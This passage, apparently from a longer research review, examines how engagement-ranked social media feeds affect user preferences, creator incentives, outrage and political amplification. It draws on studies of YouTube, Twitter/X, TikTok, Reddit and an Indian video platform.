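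If tastes are fixed, showing people the items they are most likely to click both maximizes clicks and minimizes harm, because they look for content on their own less often. If tastes change, it may not minimize harm. Suppose people accept the feed's harmless suggestions 80% of the time and otherwise choose for themselves, and 5% of their own choices are harmful. The probability of harm is then 1%. Harmless dieting videos might raise acceptance to 90% but also make people more curious about dangerous diets, so that 20% of their own choices are harmful. The probability of harm would double to 2%. Chee and colleagues prove that some natural ways of optimizing a feed can perform arbitrarily badly when tastes respond to it.

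### Boredom as a brake

Most of these models assume that seeing more of something makes people want more of it, but repetition can also ruin a favorite song. *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* (Knight, 2026) describes a model in which enjoyment of a style rises with familiarity, peaks, and then falls. Boredom slows the feedback loop, since a feed that keeps repeating a favorite eventually makes it less attractive.

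The brake doesn't guarantee a good feed. In Knight's model, a recommender may treat engagement as a fixed sign of quality, when it depends on how often people have already encountered a style. The recommender plays a good style until people tire of it, then switches to a poor one, and switches back when people don't like that much. Dolan (2026) writes in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* that the recommender never learns that a rest would have restored people's enjoyment of the good style. Its predictions can still be nearly perfect, because they correctly describe the boredom its own choices produce.

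In the model, moderately inaccurate recommendations work better. Mistakes give people a break from their favorites and a chance to start liking unfamiliar styles, much as a few random posts would have brought cycling back in the earlier example. Too many mistakes make the recommendations worse again. A recommender that accounts for boredom can still go wrong if it judges results too soon. Knight imagines a platform testing early hip-hop on fans of disco and funk in 1978. Engagement is low, so the platform drops the genre before listeners have time to learn to like it.

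Knight tested the model with a thousand simulated trials and no human participants. The model also concerns styles of music and film, not degrees of political hostility, so it doesn't show whether someone who tires of mild political clips is more likely to turn to gardening or to angrier clips. In the Netflix experiment, the increase in viewing held steady or grew over the 60 days, but a taste that takes years to go stale would barely have changed in that time.

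### Bots and real viewers on YouTube

Outside simulations, researchers have mostly studied YouTube, and two kinds of study appear to disagree. In audits, bots watch some videos and then blindly follow the recommendations. Several audits found that this led to increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false videos. Records of real people's viewing suggest that they reach extreme videos more often from other websites or through subscriptions than through recommendations. In these records, extreme videos are also not common late in long sessions driven by recommendations.

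Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, ask how a recommender could favor extreme content without driving its consumption. They simulate 600 users and 600 videos in five political categories from far left to far right. The far-left and far-right categories have 75 videos each and appeal to few people. The recommender suggests videos that similar users have watched, 20 at a time.

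When simulated users picked at random from the suggestions, as a bot might, they saw more and more videos from both extremes. For those who started with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose modestly over 20 steps, from about 13% to 17%. Far-right videos made up 12.5% of the whole catalog. When users chose according to their own preferences, those who started in the center rarely saw or picked extreme videos. On average, users who chose by preference watched less extreme content from the recommendations than they would have from the whole catalog.

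So the findings from bots and from viewing records can both be accurate. Recommendations may lead toward niche videos, but most people choose not to watch them, and the system learns from those choices. This doesn't depend on the videos being extreme. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that the same could happen with videos about Japanese carpentry.

They tried only one set of parameters, and they present the model as proof that a simple explanation exists, not as a realistic picture of YouTube. The simulated users' preferences never change, so the model explains why people with fixed tastes might ignore extreme recommendations, but it can't rule out that some people gradually come to want them.

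In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) gave bots the viewing histories of real people, using more than 150 Google accounts. Each bot first watched the videos that one person had watched, for half as long as that person had. Some bots then kept following the person's choices, while others switched to picking from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. The difference between the two groups estimates what the person's own choices add to the recommendations.

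On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than those that copied real people, and the gap was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant within about 30 videos, while the homepage recommendations changed more slowly. These results are good evidence against the idea that YouTube, at least after its 2019 changes, was pushing partisan viewers further than they wanted to go.

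But the bot study doesn't show where those viewers' tastes came from. A person may have picked up partisan tastes from years of recommendations and now choose more partisan content than the system recommends. A bot has no tastes to change, so no bot study can detect such a shift, however long it runs.

### How long would a shift take?

To detect preference shift, researchers need to randomly vary the recommendations that real people receive. In *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (PNAS, 2025), Liu and colleagues report four such experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They built a YouTube-like site with real videos and recommendations, and altered the recommendations so that some people got a balanced choice and others a slanted one. Even heavy slanting had limited effects on people's views about policy.

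These experiments make a fast and powerful effect unlikely, but they can't exclude a slow one. Suppose each video in the model by De Pasquale and colleagues moves a viewer only a thousandth of the way toward its stance. Five videos would move someone from 0.520 to 0.522, a change too small for an experiment of this size to detect. A thousand would move the same person to 0.82. Real influence may fade between sessions or weaken with repetition, which would make the total much smaller. Experiments that change people's feeds for weeks or months are better suited to finding slow effects, but most compare whole rankings and don't isolate this loop.

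Short-video feeds are useful for studying this question because people watch so many videos. In a 2024 study, Zannettou and colleagues collected TikTok histories donated by 347 people, covering 9.2 million recommended videos, or about 26,500 per person. Daily time on the app rose the longer people had used it, while their attention to the videos held steady at around 45%. The added time could reflect changing tastes, better recommendations or habit. People who lost interest may also have quit TikTok before the researchers could ask for their data.

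Most audits of short-video feeds use bots. Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran 323 audits of TikTok before and just after the 2024 US presidential election, using bots that watched about 394,000 videos in total. Bots that started with Republican videos received about 11.8% more content matching their side than bots that started with Democratic ones. The feed therefore responded differently to the two sides over roughly 1,200 videos per audit, but the audits did not measure how a person's views would have changed over the same videos.

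In Kalra's experiment on an Indian video platform, users who got random posts saw fewer toxic ones but shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. If their tastes had quickly adapted to the new feed, that proportion would probably have fallen. It seems more likely that people kept looking for what they already liked, at least while the experiment lasted.

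## How do creators respond to feeds ranked by engagement?

The arguments so far mostly treat the supply of posts as fixed, but people who write posts usually want readers and can change what they write. Suppose the author of the clear explanation of the new bus network notices that the taunt reached far more people. The author's next explanation opens with a jab at bus passengers and gets more replies, so the ranking shows it more widely, and other authors copy the style. The ranking model then trains on logs that contain more jabs, so it gets better at predicting who will react to them. Someone who follows the same accounts in a chronological feed sees the jabs too, even though the ordering of that feed hasn't changed.

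Better prediction can strengthen this loop. If a system reliably finds the posts that get the most engagement, creators have a reason to raise engagement in whatever way is easiest. If it predicts engagement badly, it spreads posts almost at random, and creators learn little from seeing which ones spread.

Creators can adapt to a ranking algorithm without knowing its weights. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an audit of Reddit's r/popular feed, links a post's rank to the engagement it gets. It also cites research on YouTube creators who adjust their work to suit the algorithm without knowing how it works. X's label for posts written to attract replies suggests that the company has seen similar behavior.

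### Quality and tricks

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who can raise engagement in two ways. They can invest in quality, for example by checking facts, which users like. Or they can use tricks, such as a misleading headline or an offensive tone, which users dislike but which cost less. If q is the amount of quality in a post and g the amount of tricks, one version of the model is

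engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + γg

value to the user = α + q − g/t

Here a unit of quality takes 1 unit of effort, and a unit of tricks takes γ, which is less than 1. A post made with no effort is worth α to the user, and t is the user's tolerance for tricks. Each creator makes one post and gains 1 if the platform shows it, but loses the effort spent either way. The platform leaves out posts with negative value to the user, because the user would ignore them, and shows the post with the most engagement among the rest. The model assumes that the platform predicts engagement perfectly and that users can judge a post before reading it.

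In this model, tricks and quality rise together, as in a careful investigation published under a lurid headline. Because tricks take less effort than quality, a creator adds them until the post is only just worth reading. Any more would drive the user away unless the creator also added quality. If α and t are both 1, a post can contain one unit of tricks and no quality. A post with 1.5 units of tricks needs half a unit of quality, and its value to the user is still zero. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all users are equally tolerant and tricks take some effort, a post with more tricks never has less quality in equilibrium, where no creator can gain by changing strategy alone.

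Their test on real data is less convincing. They used a survey in which 1,730 people rated tweets in their feeds by how angry the writer seemed, and they treated anger as a trick and the number of likes as a sign of quality. The two had a correlation of 0.13 in engagement-ranked feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones. Both figures are small. Likes are also a form of engagement, so the result may only mean that angry tweets attract likes.

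### When random posts would serve users better

The table applies the model to two competing creators, with α and t both equal to 1.

| Ranking | Cost of a unit of tricks (γ) | Average quality shown | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| By engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Random | Any | 0 | 1 |
| By quality alone | Any | 0.67 | 1.67 |

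When the platform picks posts at random, effort doesn't improve a creator's chances, so creators add neither quality nor tricks, and users get plain posts worth 1 each. When it ranks by engagement, competition leads creators to add tricks until almost none of that value is left. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if users are equally tolerant, engagement ranking always leaves them worse off than random recommendations, as long as a post made with no effort has some value. If it has none, both methods leave users with nothing.

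Users can do better under engagement ranking when they differ from one another. In a version based on Kleinberg and his coauthors' model of moreish content, two groups of viewers differ in how much they value the videos compared with whatever else they could be doing. If the difference is not too large, engagement ranking can beat random recommendations, probably because a video that is only just worthwhile for the choosier viewers is clearly worthwhile for the rest. If the difference is large, creators can target each group separately, and engagement ranking can again do worse than random.

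The table also shows that average quality falls as tricks take more effort, because a creator will put in at most 1 unit of effort to be shown, and effort that goes into tricks is not available for quality. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms publish their ranking rules, as X does, so that creators waste less effort working out how to game them. But when tricks take less effort in the table, the value to the user falls from 0.08 to zero even though average quality rises, because the extra tricks cancel out the extra quality. Publishing the rules could therefore produce better-researched posts that readers enjoy no more than before.

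Ranking by quality alone is best for users in this example. It can even produce more engagement than engagement ranking if users vary enough in their tolerance for tricks, because under engagement ranking each creator then aims at a narrow group, has little to gain from winning it, and invests little. If users are equally tolerant, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking. In practice, platforms can't observe quality directly, but Immorlica and colleagues think occasional feedback from users could provide a rough measure.

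In two other models, a platform can reward good work with exposure. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), an advertising-funded platform with complete information can get creators to produce what is best for viewers. When creators have private information, the platform can support fewer of them, and whole categories of content may disappear. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) considers newcomers, who must decide how much effort to make before the platform knows anything about them. They gain little from quality if they get few early views and then face a standard that is too easy or too hard to meet. The proposed remedy includes a guaranteed number of trial views and a published standard for getting more.

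### Which prediction errors matter once creators adapt

Besides rewarding clickbait, a platform can steer creators wrong by misjudging what people like, because creators will then make content for the tastes it has estimated. In *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, Wang, Xu and Li (2025) compare the damage done by two kinds of error in these estimates, bias and variance. Bias is systematic error, such as always underestimating minority interests. Variance is error from noise in the data, such as a few accidental clicks. Platforms usually accept some bias to reduce variance, through a setting called regularization that shrinks the estimates toward zero.

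Suppose a reader's taste for cooking is 0.8 and for cycling 0.6, and the platform has the reader's reactions to nine cooking posts and one cycling post. With strong regularization (a setting of 9 in the standard formula), the average estimates are 0.40 for cooking and 0.06 for cycling. The cycling estimate shrinks much more because it rests on less evidence. If every existing post is about one topic or the other, this does no harm. The platform correctly puts cooking first, and the shrinkage makes a stray click less likely to reverse the order. But if creators can mix the topics, they will match their posts to the estimates and write almost entirely about cooking. On a scale where a perfect blend scores 1, their posts would score 0.88 with this reader.

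Wang, Xu and Li conclude that once creators adapt, a platform should generally use weaker regularization, accepting more random error to reduce systematic error. Adaptation makes the clearest difference for people who mostly like popular content. For people who prefer niche content, regularization should be weak whether or not creators adapt. Weaker regularization also worked better in experiments with film ratings and Amazon product reviews.

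In this model, an item's value to a user is how well it matches their true tastes, so creators can't exploit a discrepancy between engagement and value. More accurate estimates of those tastes improve both what the platform recommends and what creators make. In the model by Immorlica and colleagues, by contrast, the platform already predicts engagement perfectly, and what creators do to earn engagement harms users.

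### When Twitter boosted some authors

*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) provides the best field evidence that creators respond to engagement. It analyzes an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users in September 2021. Twitter randomly chose a third of these users and multiplied their posts' ranking scores by 16 for about two weeks. Users couldn't see how often Twitter showed their posts, but they could see the likes, retweets and replies their posts received.

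The boost raised average engagement from 269 to 724 reactions per author. The median was 8 for both boosted and unboosted authors, so a small share of authors must have received most of the extra reactions. In the two weeks after the boost ended, boosted authors spent about 1% more time on Twitter than the others, wrote 1.7% more tweets, and gave other people 1.9% more reactions.

Authors vary widely in how much they respond to reactions. Mummalaneni and colleagues estimate that one extra reaction led the average author to spend about 8 more seconds on Twitter over the following two weeks, while the most responsive 1% spent more than two extra minutes. The most responsive authors tended to have older accounts and more followers but to use Twitter on fewer days.

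Mummalaneni and colleagues suggest that a platform could use such estimates in its ranking:

score = s × (1 + λθ)

Here s is the predicted engagement from the reader, θ is how much one more reaction would increase the author's activity, and λ is a weight the company chooses. This would be a different objective, because the platform would show readers some posts to encourage their authors. Mummalaneni and colleagues acknowledge that readers might enjoy those posts less.

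The experiment shows that engagement affects how much people write, but it did not measure what kind of posts they wrote. Mummalaneni and colleagues cite two studies of that question. In one, Reddit users who received awards then wrote posts similar to the ones that had won. The other, on an image-sharing platform, found the opposite.

### Does approval teach outrage?

The most direct evidence is about posts that express moral outrage. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) found that posts using moral and emotional language tend to spread further, and a 2025 replication and meta-analysis confirmed the effect. If creators learn from approval, they should express more outrage over time.

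Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, tested this on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 Supreme Court confirmation hearings. The other half, who were less political, had tweeted about a passenger United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane. A classifier trained on 26,000 labeled tweets identified expressions of outrage.

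When the likes and shares for someone's outraged tweets doubled, they expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. This estimate controls for how much the person tweeted, their number of followers, their recent outrage and the feedback on their other tweets. Feedback had less effect on people who had been tweeting for longer and on people in more ideologically extreme networks. People in extreme networks expressed more outrage to begin with, perhaps because they had already learned from others' posts what was normal there.

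An effect of 2% to 3% is small, though it could build up if it recurred over many days. Brady and colleagues also caution that these data can't establish cause. People who express more outrage may choose to follow more extreme accounts, for example, so their outrage could shape their network.

In two experiments with 120 participants each, people scrolled through a simulated Twitter feed and then chose, thirty times, whether to post an outraged or a neutral political tweet. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants increasingly chose them, even if their initial feed had been entirely neutral. In the second, participants who had seen a neutral feed got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose those instead. So likes can lead people to post less outrage as well as more, depending on which posts the audience and the ranking reward.

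These experiments establish cause, but only in an artificial setting. Participants had an incentive to collect likes, and they chose between ready-made tweets instead of writing their own. On a real platform, many people care more about what their friends think than about likes, or don't want to be rude to get a few more.

### What experiments on readers leave out

Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, that research on feeds focuses too much on individual readers. Some experiments find that changing people's feeds has no measurable effect on their political attitudes, while others find some effect. Clementson argues that ranking could do serious damage either way, because it rewards certain messages, which shows authors what spreads and gradually changes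 what is available for anyone to read.

A simple formula makes the argument more precise. Let R be 1 for a reader with an engagement-ranked feed and 0 for a reader with a chronological one, and let p be the share of all users who have ranked feeds. Some outcome for the reader, such as hostility toward the other party, is then

outcome = aR + bp

plus whatever else affects it. The effect of the reader's own ranking is a, and b is the effect of the posts that authors write because other people's feeds are ranked. An experiment that gives a few thousand people a chronological feed leaves p almost unchanged. Both groups read posts from the same authors, so b cancels out of the comparison and the experiment measures only a. Switching the whole platform from chronological to ranked feeds would change the outcome by a + b. An experiment could find no effect at all while b was large.

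But the formula doesn't determine whether b is large or even harmful. If engagement ranking encouraged authors to write clearer explanations, b could be a benefit. The experiments described earlier that hid toxic or offensive posts gave conflicting results on whether people then write fewer such posts themselves. Those experiments changed what people saw, not how much engagement their own posts received, so they test only indirectly how creators respond to engagement.

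Measuring b is hard because a platform usually changes its ranking for nearly everyone at once, leaving no comparison group with a different supply of posts. Researchers can compare the platform before and after the change, but elections and other news also affect what people write. Randomly assigning boosts to individual authors doesn't solve the problem either. As Mummalaneni and colleagues point out, if Twitter had multiplied everyone's scores by 16, the order of posts would have stayed the same, so nobody would have received a boost.

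Changes to the whole platform can also complicate experiments on readers. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) criticizes a study of Facebook's feed during the 2020 US election for not accounting for temporary emergency changes to the ranking, which Facebook had made to limit false claims of voter fraud. The feed that the study treated as Facebook's normal ranking was therefore unusual for part of the time.

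A platform could estimate b more accurately by randomly assigning rankings to whole communities, such as cities or language groups whose members mostly read each other's posts. Authors in a community with a new ranking would have a reason to write differently, and researchers could compare their posts with those from other communities. The comparison would need many communities to be precise, and posts that crossed between them would make the difference harder to measure. A smaller experiment could test the learning step alone by boosting only an author's calm posts, or only the hostile ones, and recording what that author wrote over the next few months.

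## What do engagement-ranked feeds amplify, compared with other feeds?

Most studies of amplification on X compare its ranked feed with a chronological one. If the ranked feed is angrier, the cause can't simply be that people chose to follow angry accounts, because both feeds reflect that choice. But people may prefer the angrier posts from those accounts and have no way to ask for them. To check this, researchers have to ask people about the posts.

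### The same users' tweets, ranked and unranked

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one and asked users about the posts in each. Between February 11 and 27, 2023, they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and covered the page so that participants couldn't read them before answering questions. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed.

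Participants then rated these tweets, about twenty per person, in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy each author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. If they thought a tweet was political, they also rated how far left or right it was, whether it expressed hostility toward the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. Finally, for each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

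The table gives the difference between the ranked and the chronological tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Partisanship (distance from the political center) | +0.24 |
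| Hostility toward the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings of individual tweets followed bell curves, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that a random tweet from the ranked feed was angrier than a random tweet from the chronological feed about 63% of the time. For political tweets, the figure would be 70%. The increase in hostility was moderate, since its difference of 0.24 would correspond to 57%.

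Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, and only one failed. They had expected the ranked tweets to make people happier and less angry, since platforms choose rankings that keep people coming back, but readers reported more of all four emotions. GPT-4, a language model, produced a similar pattern when it answered the same questions about the tweets' emotion, partisanship and hostility, so the ratings of the tweets themselves did not depend much on who gave them.

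The last two rows of the table matter most for the case against engagement ranking, which assumes that people value the posts a ranking selects less than the posts they displace. People liked the ranked selection of tweets slightly better overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the ones those displaced, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. This fits the earlier suggestion that people value most kinds of posts more when they are more engaging, but value some kinds less.

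However, hostility may not explain all of the dislike. A ranked feed can also include tweets from strangers, and a political tweet from a stranger may be unwelcome even if it is polite.

The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in a 2020 national survey. About 53% of participants were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% in that survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, because people follow accounts they found through the ranked feed and may write posts in a style that ranks well. Both effects would make the two feeds more alike, so the comparison could understate the long-term effect of ranking.

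### A feed built from what people said they wanted

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then kept the ten tweets with the most points, breaking ties at random. If someone said yes to fourteen of the twenty tweets, the new feed contained ten of those fourteen, chosen at random.

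Tweets in this feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in the engagement-ranked feed, and more happiness. They were also less partisan and less hostile between the parties. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents, and nearly all of the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the two feeds in how the tweets made people feel about either party.

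So people did object to hostility, but mostly when it was aimed at them. Readers may therefore want, on reflection, some of the one-sidedness that critics blame on engagement ranking. In a Facebook study that Milli and colleagues discuss, Agan and colleagues found the reverse for race and religion. Ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Milli and colleagues suggest that favoring one's own political side may be a more deliberate preference than favoring one's own race or religion.

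When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility toward the other side, instead of at random, hostile tweets became much rarer and the feed no longer favored the reader's own side more than the other two feeds did. The exercise had only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to include. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might find some from opponents that readers would welcome.

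### The values X promotes

The study that Engadget reported, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared what X's feed promotes with what 715 American users said matters to them in life. The researchers recruited the sample in September and October 2024 and matched it to the US population on ethnicity, gender and partisanship. Participants rated their own values on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scale, which covers 19 basic values such as caring, tradition and hedonism. A language model trained on human judgments then estimated which of these values each post expressed.

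Epstein and colleagues measured amplification by estimating how the values in a post affected its promotion into the "For You" feed. They used only posts from accounts each person followed, so strangers' posts can't explain their result, though they might explain the result found by Milli and colleagues.

X most strongly promoted posts expressing what Schwartz calls conservation values (security, tradition and obeying rules; regression coefficient 0.133). It slightly promoted posts expressing openness to change (0.034). It demoted posts expressing self-enhancement (achievement and power; −0.036) and, more strongly, those expressing self-transcendence (care for other people and nature; −0.054).

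Epstein and colleagues then put the 19 values in order twice, once by how much each person cared about them and once by how much X amplified them. The rank correlation between two such orders is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Across all users it averaged −0.150, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.169 to −0.132. People's own values had a positive correlation of 0.302 with the values expressed by the accounts they followed, and the two parties did not differ on this. They did differ on most of the other comparisons:

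| Correlation of users' own values with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values X amplified, replication | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values users thought X amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The relation between values and amplification was close to zero for Republicans and changed sign in the replication. For Democrats, it was negative both times.

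A correlation of −0.150 is weak. A typical value sat roughly 8.3 places apart in the two orders of 19 values, compared with about 7.7 places if the orders were unrelated and about 6.5 places for the accounts people followed. The ranking therefore moved people from a feed that somewhat reflected their values to a selection that ran slightly counter to those values.

The ranking of values by how much X amplifies them also seems to describe X's users in general, not each person's own feed. If so, the negative correlation means that X tends to promote values most people rank low, such as obedience to rules, and demote values they rank high, such as caring. It would not mean that X tailors each person's feed to promote the values that person dislikes.

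### Do replies explain it?

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly like and repost what agrees with their values, but they also reply to posts that offend them, and X gives replies a heavy weight. Epstein and colleagues cite Twitter's 2023 code as giving a reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. NYU's center relayed a reading that puts the ratio twice as high.

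Even at the lower ratio, replies could supply most of the points, although they made up only 6.8% of the likes, reposts and replies in the study. If a reply counted 27 times as much as any other action, replies would supply about two-thirds of the points. At the ten-to-one ratio between replies and likes that X published in August 2026, they would supply about 42%.

The direct evidence is thin, though. Epstein and colleagues had 961 recorded actions from 149 participants. If 6.8% of those were replies, the last row of the table rests on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues write that researchers still need to test the explanation causally and with more data. Epstein also told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that the study was observational and that the reason for the partisan gap was unclear. X may contain more right-wing posts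 for Democrats to argue with, or Democrats may be more inclined to argue.

X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment. In the ragebait post described earlier, Bier wrote that the finding about replies "is no longer true", citing the larger weight for friends' posts. X introduced that weight almost two years after Epstein and colleagues collected their data, so the change doesn't contradict their results. Ordinary replies still counted for much more than likes.

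### Which political side gains

Twitter itself ran the largest comparison of this kind. When it introduced its ranked feed, it kept a randomly chosen control group, including nearly two million daily active accounts, on a chronological feed. In *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (2022), Huszár and colleagues used this group to compare the reach of politicians' tweets with and without ranking. In six of seven countries, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. It also favored right-leaning news sources in the United States. But they found no evidence that it amplified far-left or far-right parties more than moderate ones.

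That last result can be consistent with the rise in partisanship that Milli and colleagues measured, because Huszár and colleagues classified politicians by party, while Milli and colleagues had readers rate single tweets. A politician from a moderate party can write a very partisan tweet. Twitter had also changed owners and revised its ranking between the two studies.

The lean to the right has lasted through those changes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized experiment on X without the company's cooperation, mainly to measure effects on political attitudes. According to Timothy Graham, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, they found that the ranked feed contained 2.9 percentage points more right-leaning content than the chronological one, or 2.5 points more when counting only political posts.

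A ranking can amplify conservatives without a rule in its code that favors them. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts on X with the most likes, reposts and replies expressed values closer to Republicans' than to Democrats'. A ranking that learns from such reactions would lean whichever way the reactions do.

Amplification is harder to measure on TikTok. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports partisan imbalances that could come from the ranking or from the supply of videos. Separating the two requires a comparison feed that draws on the same supply without ranking it.

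### Does a smarter algorithm drift further?

Stanford HAI's summary of the work by Epstein and colleagues, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), makes a stronger claim than the paper does. It says that the smarter the algorithm gets at reading people's behavior, the further it drifts from what they care about. Epstein and colleagues compared two feeds from one period and did not vary how good the algorithm was, so their results can't show whether a better one would drift further. The summary also says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but in the paper's data, the posts people liked and reposted agreed with their values.

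The audits of X and Twitter's own experiment compared a ranked feed with an unranked one, so they show the combined effect of everything the ranking does. None of them was the direct test proposed earlier, which would compare a better predictor with a worse one while keeping the weights and candidate posts the same. The Netflix experiment wasn't that test either, because it changed some weights along with the predictions.

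Two other studies come closer. One removed prediction, and the other simulated rankings that used more or less information about each reader.

### Removing prediction in India

Sorting posts by predictions that contain no information is the same as shuffling them. The random feed that Kalra tested on an Indian video platform with nearly 200 million users is therefore at the low end of the scale of accuracy, and the platform's normal feed is much further up. In the November 2024 draft of *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, one million users got random posts and four million kept the personalized ranking. The total of 8 million given earlier comes from the later version, titled *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (Kalra, 2026).

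The draft's figures suggest that the ranking amplified toxic posts moderately. Exposure to toxic posts was 27% lower on the random feed, but people also used the app less. The draft describes the 35% drop in use as a drop in time, of around five minutes a day. Posts viewed fell by only 14%, from 247 a month to 212. On those figures, the share of viewed posts that were toxic was about 15% smaller on the random feed than on the ranked one. This is a better basis than the earlier estimate, which treated the 35% as a drop in posts and reached the opposite conclusion.

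Most of the average change came from users who had seen the most toxic content before the experiment. They would have seen 38 toxic posts a month under the normal ranking. They shared 34% fewer toxic posts on the random feed, largely because they used the platform less. In a later survey, they reported spending more time on other platforms, so their total exposure may have fallen by less than 27%.

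Users also made up for part of the change by searching for posts that the random feed did not show them. On average, they shared the toxic posts they did see at an 18% higher rate. Kalra estimates, from a model fitted to the data, that cutting a person's exposure to toxic posts by 1% cuts their sharing of such posts by only 0.16%. For the users who saw the most of these posts, the ranking seems mainly to have shown them what they already wanted.

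The experiment can't show what happens between the two ends of the scale. Exposure to toxic posts might rise steadily as predictions improve, or it might rise at first, when the system learns that such posts are popular, and then fall as it learns which users dislike them.

### Personalizing the ranking on Reddit

*Personalized Rankings and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2023) comes closest to holding the objective fixed while improving the prediction. The study covers Reddit's largest politics community, where people post and discuss news articles. It counts comments as engagement and measures an article's quality by its publisher's credibility rating.

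To work out how people would respond to a different ranking, Moehring first had to separate the effect of a post's position from the effect of its appeal. Reddit's published code made this possible. The site gives each post a score, and two posts swap places when one score passes the other. Just before and after a swap, the two scores are almost the same, but the positions differ. By comparing comments around these swaps, Moehring found that moving from second place to first brings a post 43.6% more comments.

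Moehring then estimated each person's tendency to comment on different publishers, and simulated two rankings that both maximize comments. One gives everyone the same order, and the other tailors the order to each reader.

Suppose a credible article and an unreliable one compete for first place. One reader comments on the credible article 3% of the time and on the unreliable one 1% of the time. A second reader comments on them 1% and 2% of the time, respectively. A ranking shared by both readers puts the credible article first because its average comment rate is higher, at 2% against 1.5%. A personalized ranking puts the unreliable one first for the second reader. If an article in second place gets 70% of the comments it would get in first, as Moehring's estimate implies, personalization raises the total number of comments by about 5%.

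Similarly, in the simulation, readers who usually commented on credible publishers continued to see them, while those who usually commented on less credible publishers saw even more of them. The articles each person engaged with became less politically diverse, and right-leaning publishers gained the most engagement. Both rankings slightly raised the share of negative comments for the average user, but under personalization that share varied more from person to person and rose most among people who preferred less credible publishers.

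However, the common ranking did not meaningfully improve the average reader's news, and it reduced engagement by about 2%. So in this case better prediction mostly widened the gap between readers without making the average much worse. Moehring calculates that adding credibility to the objective would raise the average share of engagement with highly credible publishers by 6.8 percentage points for the same 2% loss of engagement.

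These responses are simulated from how people commented under Reddit's existing ranking. The simulation assumes that people's tastes stay the same when their feed changes, and it leaves out readers who never comment. Credibility is also different from hostility and from value to the user. A reliable newspaper can publish an article that provokes a bitter argument, and a reader may benefit from a publisher with a poor credibility rating.

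## Do engagement-ranked feeds change people's political attitudes?

A feed can make people angry briefly without changing what they think of the other party. In the study by Milli and colleagues, readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets, but they were asked right after each tweet. To find a lasting effect, researchers have to change people's feeds for days or weeks and then ask them about politics in general. They usually measure affective polarization by asking people to rate their warmth toward each party from 0 to 100.

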